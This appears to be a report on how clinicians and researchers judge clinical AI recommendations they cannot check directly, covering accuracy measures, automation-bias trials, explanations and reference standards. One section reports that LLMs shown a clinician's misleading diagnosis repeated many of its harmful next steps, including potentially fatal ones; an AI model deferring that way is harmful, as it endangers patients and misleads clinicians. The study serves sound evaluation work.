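# Assessing clinical AI recommendations that clinicians cannot check themselves

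## What clinical decision support is, and why its recommendations are hard to check

A clinical decision support system is software that gives advice about a particular patient to the person making a decision about that patient's care, usually a doctor or nurse but sometimes the patient. In the traditional form, described in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), the software matches the patient's characteristics against a computerised store of medical knowledge and presents the clinician with an assessment or a recommendation. Much of this advice is simple, such as the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. More advanced systems suggest a diagnosis, estimate a risk or propose a treatment, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence.

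People who receive a recommendation from a clinical decision support system often cannot tell whether it is right. They may lack the training or the test results, and sometimes nobody could tell at the time. Other people can still find out how good the system's advice is overall, because a system that advises on thousands of patients leaves a record they can check.

### From readable rules to free text

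Clinical decision support programs date from the 1970s. Sutton and colleagues divide them into knowledge-based systems, in which people write the rules as IF-THEN statements, and systems in which the software derives its own decision procedure from data, using statistics or machine learning.

The best known of the early rule-based programs is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules treated the fact that an organism was round and Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) as strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it belonged to the genus *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows how a doctor could question the program. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it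 was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the one it still had to check. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal behind that rule. Typing HOW beside an established fact showed where it came from, which might be another rule or the doctor's own answer to an earlier question. A doctor who disagreed with the conclusion could therefore find the step to disagree with, which is the kind of independent review that US regulators still ask about.

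However, Randall Davis, who built the explanation facility, pointed out that MYCIN had no justifications for its rules, as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts. The doctor could see that the program had applied a rule, but had to know some microbiology already to judge whether the rule was any good.

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, covers far more of medicine. The user enters findings and gets a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DXplain's knowledge base has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points relating the two. A doctor can read the evidence for one disease on the list, but nobody reviews all of those data points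 at the bedside.

Statistical risk scores use weights derived from patient records. A typical score assigns points to factors such as age, blood pressure and a laboratory result, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can redo the sum, but that doesn't show whether the weights are right, because they summarise a large number of patients whom the reader has never seen. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, use "data-driven" for all systems whose models come from large patient datasets, whether by complex statistics or by machine learning.

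Clinicians cannot even check the arithmetic of an image classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled pictures. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* lists radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology among the specialties where these classifiers have shown promise. Such a network cannot discuss a case with a clinician. It turns a photograph of a mole into a probability of melanoma using a very large number of numerical weights, few of which correspond to anything a dermatologist could name.

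Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn to predict text. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* contrasts them with conventional prediction models, whose designers fix the output in advance as a class or a probability. An LLM can take in a patient's story, propose a list of diagnoses and respond to further questions as more information arrives. It often gives well-written reasons for its answers, but these resemble MYCIN's only superficially. MYCIN printed the rules it had actually applied, whereas an LLM generates its explanation the same way it generates all its other text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that the output can be fluent and convincing even when the reasoning is incomplete or the details of the case do not support it.

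In 2020, Sutton and colleagues wrote that learned systems were not yet widely used, but that has changed. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of the 1,692 respondents used AI professionally. Nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

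### Who cannot check, and what stands in the way

A cardiologist who has to make sense of a rash is effectively a generalist, and the OpenEvidence data suggest that clinicians are often in this position. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the same research, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. The heaviest users per month were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and prescribe after shorter training than doctors. In other countries, practitioners at a similar level may work with no doctor nearby, as many of Kenya's clinical officers do. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, who published the research in *JAMA*, counted and classified the questions but did not check the answers. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence.

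Physicians ask more often about treatment (33.1% of their questions) than diagnosis (13.9%), but most published evaluations concern diagnosis and examination questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the research, concludes that the reliability of these tools in choosing a treatment or a dose remains largely unknown.

Patients are even less able to check than clinicians. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that people who use chatbots for health do so, among other reasons, to make their own diagnoses. Nearly all of these users called the information helpful, but they were judging how the answers felt, and wrong answers can feel helpful too.

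Even a specialist cannot check a recommendation directly when it relies on a pattern that no person can see. Sutton and colleagues note that developers are building systems to use data that humans could not otherwise obtain or interpret. Suppose software reports a high risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram that looks normal to a cardiologist. The trace will still look normal when the cardiologist rereads it, and more training would not help because no textbook describes the pattern.

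Lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to checking a recommendation, and the others call for different remedies. For example, software might suggest to a nurse practitioner that a patient's tiredness and sore joints come from lupus, an autoimmune disease. If the practitioner cannot check this because they have seen very few cases of lupus, a call to a rheumatologist may solve the problem.

If the clinic cannot run the antibody tests, the rheumatologist cannot check the recommendation either. Missing data are normal at the start of a consultation. *DxDirector*, a paper on a diagnostic LLM, notes that doctors often start with only a vague complaint, while current LLMs typically rely on complete clinical information to reach a diagnosis.

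A clinician who has the knowledge and data to check a recommendation may still not have time to do so before seeing the next patient. In *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*, the family physician Joel Gordon compares the length of every patient's chart to *Moby Dick* and says that emergency and urgent care doctors have minutes to get through it.

The last obstacle is that the correct diagnosis may not be known yet. Lupus can take months to become recognizable, and a patient who feels better or moves away may never get a firm diagnosis. *Accuracy Evaluation of GPT-Assisted Differential Diagnosis in Emergency Department* reports at least 12 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States, which are usually discovered later and often by a different clinician. The clinician who accepted the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, and so has little chance to learn from experience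 which recommendations to distrust.

### One recommendation and the record of many

Judging whether a recommendation is right takes knowledge of that patient at that time, but measuring how often a system's recommendations are right only requires that someone eventually finds out what was wrong with enough past patients. Similarly, someone who knows no meteorology can still count how often it rained after a forecast of rain.

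To count how often a clinical system is right, researchers collect a group of patients and note what the system recommended for each. They then establish what each patient actually had by a slower or more expensive method, called the reference standard, such as a biopsy, a year of follow-up or a panel of specialists, and compare the two. A biopsy result that arrives in six weeks is too late for the decision it concerns, but researchers can still use it in the count. Of the obstacles above, only an outcome that is never known also makes the count less reliable, because researchers must either leave those patients out or guess their outcomes.

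The approach can work even where experts disagree about single cases, as an early test of MYCIN shows. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They often disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so nobody could tell from the ratings whether MYCIN was right about that patient. But over all ten cases, the raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists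 and 30% for the student.

Ten cases is very few, and the best faculty specialist came within two ratings of MYCIN out of 80. The ratings also measured whether experts found the treatment acceptable, not whether it cured patients. In all ten cases, MYCIN's prescription covered the organism that the laboratory later identified, but so did the treatment the patients actually received and the prescriptions of three of the five faculty specialists, including the one with the lowest rating. How MYCIN compared with the specialists therefore depended a good deal on what the researchers chose to count.

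A record also has a use that explanations lack. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians may trust an inaccurate prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory, and that some groups of clinicians care more about a robust evaluation showing benefit to patients than about explanations. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians said validation of safety and efficacy was important to their adopting AI.

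### The basic measures, on 1,000 patients

Suppose a system looks for one disease and either flags a patient or does not. To use invented numbers, researchers run it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease according to the reference standard.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| System does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
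| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%.

Both of these measures start from whether a patient is ill, which the clinician does not know. The clinician starts from the flag and needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So although the system catches four-fifths of the sick patients and clears nine-tenths of the well ones, more than half of its flags are wrong. The absence of a flag is more reliable. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease, is 810 of 830,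 or 98%.

Accuracy, the share of all patients the system classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it works. In this example, accuracy is 89% (890 of 1,000 patients). A program that never flagged anyone would have 90% accuracy, even though it would miss every patient it was meant to find.

Predictive value depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

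If the same system is moved from a hospital clinic to a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, its positive predictive value falls to about 7%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 8 of the 10 who have the disease and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 who don't, so only 8 of its 107 alarms are genuine. A clinician who takes "90% specificity" to mean that nine in ten alarms are genuine will be badly wrong in both settings, and much more so in the general practice.

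Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. In the first group of 1,000, it might raise sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 70%. The system would then flag 95 ill patients and 270 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 26%. The better threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary test.

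Researchers compare systems without fixing a threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every ill patient scores above every healthy one.

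The table gives enough information to calculate an AUROC if the system's only scores are "flag" and "no flag". There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, the system flags the ill patient and not the healthy one. In another 23,400 it gives both patients the same score, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 11,700. The AUROC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. It measures only discrimination, meaning how well the system ranks patients. If the system stated risks, halving them all would change every risk but leave the ranking and the AUROC the same.

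All these figures are estimates, and the size of the smaller group usually limits their precision. The study above has 1,000 patients, but its sensitivity of 80% is estimated from only the 100 who were ill, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. None of the measures shows which 90 of the 170 flagged patients are false alarms.

The next section examines whether clinicians can pick them out for themselves. Later sections explain how researchers settle on a correct answer, compare systems with experts, test stated probabilities and flag doubtful cases. The report then covers how systems perform with new groups of patients, in randomised trials and in everyday use.

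## Whether clinicians can detect wrong recommendations

In the example above, 90 of the system's 170 flags were false alarms. These would do little harm if clinicians could tell which flags were false. The usual safeguard for clinical AI, in which the software only advises and a qualified person decides, depends on their being able to do so. It fails if that person accepts bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it.

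### Planting errors in the advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in AI recommendations and watching what doctors do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial from 2025 that did this. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw them after the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

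Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, marked each physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next tests. Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

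These averages cover all six patients, but the advice contained errors for only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered physicians' performance on the affected cases by about twice the average difference. Reading the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than a doctor would expect from a product on the market. That probably made the physicians' task easier, since someone who has caught one error has reason to look for more. However, errors written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those an LLM makes by itself. A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning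 Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning signals next to the advice raised scores by 7.6 points. Such signals are discussed in a later section.

### Doctors with and without AI

The ALLIANCE trial tested a real product and the errors it actually made. Prof. Valmed is an LLM-based assistant that received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. Knitza and colleagues asked 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway to diagnose three patients from published case reports, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The patients had rare diseases (Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever), and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

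Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a study in which physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided and then consulted either Prof. Valmed or conventional sources. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional sources. Physicians using Prof. Valmed needed 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

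Saving almost two minutes per patient is useful in a busy clinic, but the physicians do not seem to have spent any of that time checking the tool's recommendations. Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. Identical averages do not prove that they copied its answers, but an exploratory analysis also suggested substantial over-reliance, while physicians seldom ignored good advice. Average confidence was 57% with the tool and 39% without it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 24 points rather than 17. The control group was also overconfident, so the tool does not explain all of the overconfidence. With only three cases, one different patient could have changed the result considerably.

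Across many more studies, LLMs help doctors somewhat. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 in Hedges' g (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores). Their 2026 update covers 42 studies and puts the effect at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means the average physician with an LLM does better than about 59% of physicians without one. Most of the trials were in simulated settings, and the benefit varied widely between specialties and models.

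The meta-analysis compares doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, but it doesn't compare either group with the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues included that comparison in an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave half of 50 physicians access to an LLM. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without, a difference well within chance, even though the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

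### The arithmetic of review

A little algebra shows how a doctor and an AI can do worse together than the AI does alone. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*. When it is right, the clinician wrongly overrides it at rate *r*. When it is wrong, the clinician corrects it at rate *d*. The pair then reaches the right answer with probability

P(pair is right) = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)d

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a clinician overrides 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Together they are right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. The first term covers right advice that the clinician leaves alone, and the second covers wrong advice that the clinician corrects. In 1,000 cases, the clinician fixes 30 errors and introduces 45.

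Clinician review improves on the AI's accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *ar*, or equivalently if *d*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the clinician must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. In the table, *r* is 5%, *d* is 30%, and the AI's accuracy varies.

| AI alone is right | Pair is right | Share of errors the clinician must correct to match the AI |
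|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 20% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 95% |
| 98% | 93.7% | Impossible |

The same clinician who raises a poor system's accuracy by nine percentage points lowers an excellent system's accuracy by four. When a system is right 98% of the time, even a clinician who caught every error would lower overall accuracy by wrongly rejecting 5% of the correct recommendations, because those rejections would outnumber the system's errors.

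The formula assumes that *r* and *d* are the same for every case and stay fixed when the AI changes, and neither is likely. Clinicians presumably catch absurd errors more often than subtle ones, so if better systems make mostly subtle errors, *d* will fall as *a* rises. The formula also counts all errors as equally bad, although stopping one fatal prescription may be worth many needless overrides. And a clinician and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone but still much better than the clinician alone.

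Also, *d* counts only corrections that end in the right answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. In one group, GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step and was right in 80% of cases. These radiologists followed right advice at least 90.8% of the time and wrong advice 30.4% of the time, so they rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses. If each of those rejections had led to the right diagnosis, the radiologists would have been right in about 87% of cases.

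GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so this group was right in fewer than 80% of cases. The formula then gives a *d* of at most 37%. At least 47% of the rejections must therefore have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A radiologist needs less knowledge to suspect that advice is wrong than to work out the right diagnosis.

### Explanations as a check

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch more errors when an AI gives its reasons, as MYCIN could. Malcom and Smith describe the trial, which *JAMA* published in 2023, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians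 also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

The clinicians' unaided accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the highlighted area was plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as thin bone in an elderly patient. Jabbour's explanation was that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey.

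Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that influenced an AI's prediction, have added little to clinicians' accuracy even when the AI was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. When they also saw a heatmap, it was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

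Explanations in words could work better than coloured patches, and Spitzer and colleagues' results give this some support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did badly. When the first choice was wrong, radiologists in that group accepted it between 63% and 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that people stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

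Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors, but their figures support this less well than they support the headline result. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, about the same as the 30.4% in the step-by-step group. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so that group received better advice. The step-by-step format still did better in one analysis that adjusted for this, but it showed no significant benefit in another that was restricted to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. An accuracy of 80% on 20 cases also leaves only four wrong diagnoses for testing whether physicians can find errors.

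The effect of an explanation depends on who reads it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI's prediction was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM.

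| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The explanations rarely mentioned features that were absent from the picture. More often, they applied a vague criterion to a borderline feature. One harmless but irregular mole came with the comment that its two halves did not match, a standard warning sign of melanoma. A lay reader can see in the photograph that the halves differ and feel that they have verified the diagnosis. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that people helped by an LLM were more confident in their wrong answers.

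Even so, the LLM explanations gave lay people the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the changes in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, LLM explanations would help on balance as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. They would be dangerous with a bad AI, and a lay person cannot tell from an explanation whether the AI is bad.

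In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. AI suggestions raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions barely affected accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protects against bad advice. However, the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so they had much less accuracy to lose than the lay people, who started at about 70%. Accuracy doesn't fall when a physician who would have been wrong anyway accepts a different wrong answer.

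The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of training from that of difficulty. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. A weak diagnostician who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition, so it partly measures skill. Physicians probably resist bad advice better than lay people, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

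With LLM explanations, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), but their accuracy improved less than it did with a prediction alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including their trust in wrong recommendations.

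### When the AI hears the clinician's opinion first

The formula treats the AI's accuracy as a fixed number, but an LLM's answer depends on what the clinician types. Suppose the nurse practitioner from the previous section writes that the tired patient with sore joints probably has lupus and asks what the AI thinks. If the AI agrees, it may be repeating the practitioner's guess.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how clinicians' input affects models' recommendations, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first analysed each case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to still do its own analysis. Models shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's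 list in 93.5% of runs after seeing it, up from 65.8% when they worked alone.

The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often after seeing an expert's list of diagnoses, but the list always contained the correct one, and some of the models may only have copied it. When the researchers supplied a plausible list without the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. This effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning set to high showed no drop.

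The misleading input also contained next steps that could harm the patient, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11.1%. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried.

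Agreement from an AI that has already seen the clinician's opinion is weak evidence for someone who can't check the recommendation. When the clinician has missed the diagnosis, the AI becomes less accurate (lower *a* in the formula) and the clinician is least likely to correct it (lower *d*).

The AI's answer can also influence the clinician. When physicians in the dermatology study saw an AI diagnosis with an LLM explanation before forming their own view, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points, although the order made no difference to the accuracy of their final answers. Clinicians can avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis first and not showing it to the AI until it has answered. However, they may then miss help when it is most useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy mainly when physicians saw them before forming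 a hypothesis. Software can also alert clinicians only when its assessment conflicts with their notes, as in a system in Kenya described in the section on randomised trials.

### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

If people are poor at judging individual recommendations, it may be reasonable to follow a system because of its record, even if it doesn't explain its recommendations. Philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing about this for several years before clinicians began using LLMs.

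Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still poorly understood. Treatments with a convincing rationale have often turned out to be useless or harmful when tested. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful measurement of a system's accuracy is a better guide than an account of how it reaches its answers. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, and that people can establish a program's reliability by validating it, testing its robustness, examining its past successes and failures, and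 drawing on expert knowledge. They add that even when a doctor has good reason to trust an output, whether to act on it also depends on what the patient values.

The best objection to relying on a model's overall reliability is that it is measured across a group of patients, and a doctor's patient may be unlike that group. The age-biased model in Jabbour's trial could be fairly accurate in a hospital where most pneumonia patients are old and still mislead doctors about an 85-year-old with heart failure. London partly anticipates this objection by saying that clinicians should use systems only for the tasks on which researchers have validated them. But someone has to decide which groups to examine separately, and that is hard to do without an explanation of how the model reaches its recommendations.

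In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation produced after the fact cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If a simple explanation matches the model's behaviour 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as short scoring rules, and argues that they are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data has meaningful variables. A readable rule also lets a nurse notice that someone has typed the wrong age.

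This works better for a table of blood results than for a photograph or a patient's story, where individual pixels or words mean little. Rudin has helped develop image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, but nobody has an LLM that a clinician can read like a scoring rule. As with the risk scores in the previous section, a clinician who can read a model may still be unable to judge whether it is right.

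Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam accept Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations but reach a conclusion closer to London's. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they argue that such explanations can describe how a model behaves in general but cannot justify a particular decision. A heatmap may show that a model relied on one corner of the lung without showing which feature there affected the output, and the doctor tends to assume it was the one a doctor would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead.

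A defender of explanations can reply that this judges them by the hardest task. Developers who look at hundreds of heatmaps may discover that a model is relying on the hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, even if no doctor would learn much from one heatmap. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of heatmaps. The step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also gives much more information than a heatmap, though they warn that LLM explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

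The experiments so far support Ghassemi and London on whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations at the bedside. Explanations changed people's trust in the AI more reliably than they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Rudin's position is harder to judge from these experiments because none of them gave clinicians a model they could read in full.

### Whether the skill of checking fades

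These studies all measured clinicians who had trained mostly without AI. The correction rate *d* could fall if regular use of AI leaves clinicians out of practice.

Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists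 were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Finding polyps unaided and checking an AI's suggestions are slightly different skills, but they overlap because an endoscopist who overlooks more adenomas will also overlook more of those that the AI misses.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021, such as heavier workloads or a different mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop. Statistical adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may have concentrated less when the AI was off, which would be a problem for their patients but might pass quickly. To separate these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year and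 then test both groups without it.

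## Deciding what the correct answer was

Every accuracy figure in the last two sections depends on a reference standard for deciding the right answer, and no available standard is perfect. When the system and the standard disagree, the study counts an error against the system, even if the system was right.

### What each kind of standard misses

Physical evidence, such as a tumour under a microscope or bacteria growing in a culture, is usually the most convincing. But a biopsy needle can miss the tumour, and a culture may grow nothing if the patient has already taken antibiotics. A person also has to interpret the slide. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells.

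When no single test is decisive, researchers can combine several into a composite standard. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* gives the example of pneumonia caused by *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, for which the composite includes blood and sputum cultures. If one positive test is enough to count a patient as ill, the composite finds more ill patients than any of its tests alone, but it also includes all of their false positives.

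Researchers can also wait to see what happens to patients, since a cancer that everyone missed will usually become apparent within a few years. But some patients move away in the meantime, and others develop a disease they did not have when the system assessed them. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm in the data, as when software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and nurses prevent it.

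For many psychiatric and rheumatic diseases, and for most questions about treatment, the standard is the opinion of an expert panel. The experts see only the file, and they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders, in which agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The easiest standard to obtain is the diagnosis code in the patient's record, which hospitals enter largely for billing. Codes exist for millions of patients, but they record what the treating clinician believed. If doctors tend to miss heart attacks in young women, a system that detects the missed cases will be marked wrong on each one, and a system trained on the codes will learn to miss them too.

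### When the recommendation changes the evidence

Verification bias arises because doctors do not give everyone the decisive test. Few would biopsy a patient whose scan and AI result both look normal, so most patients with a biopsy result are ones the AI flagged.

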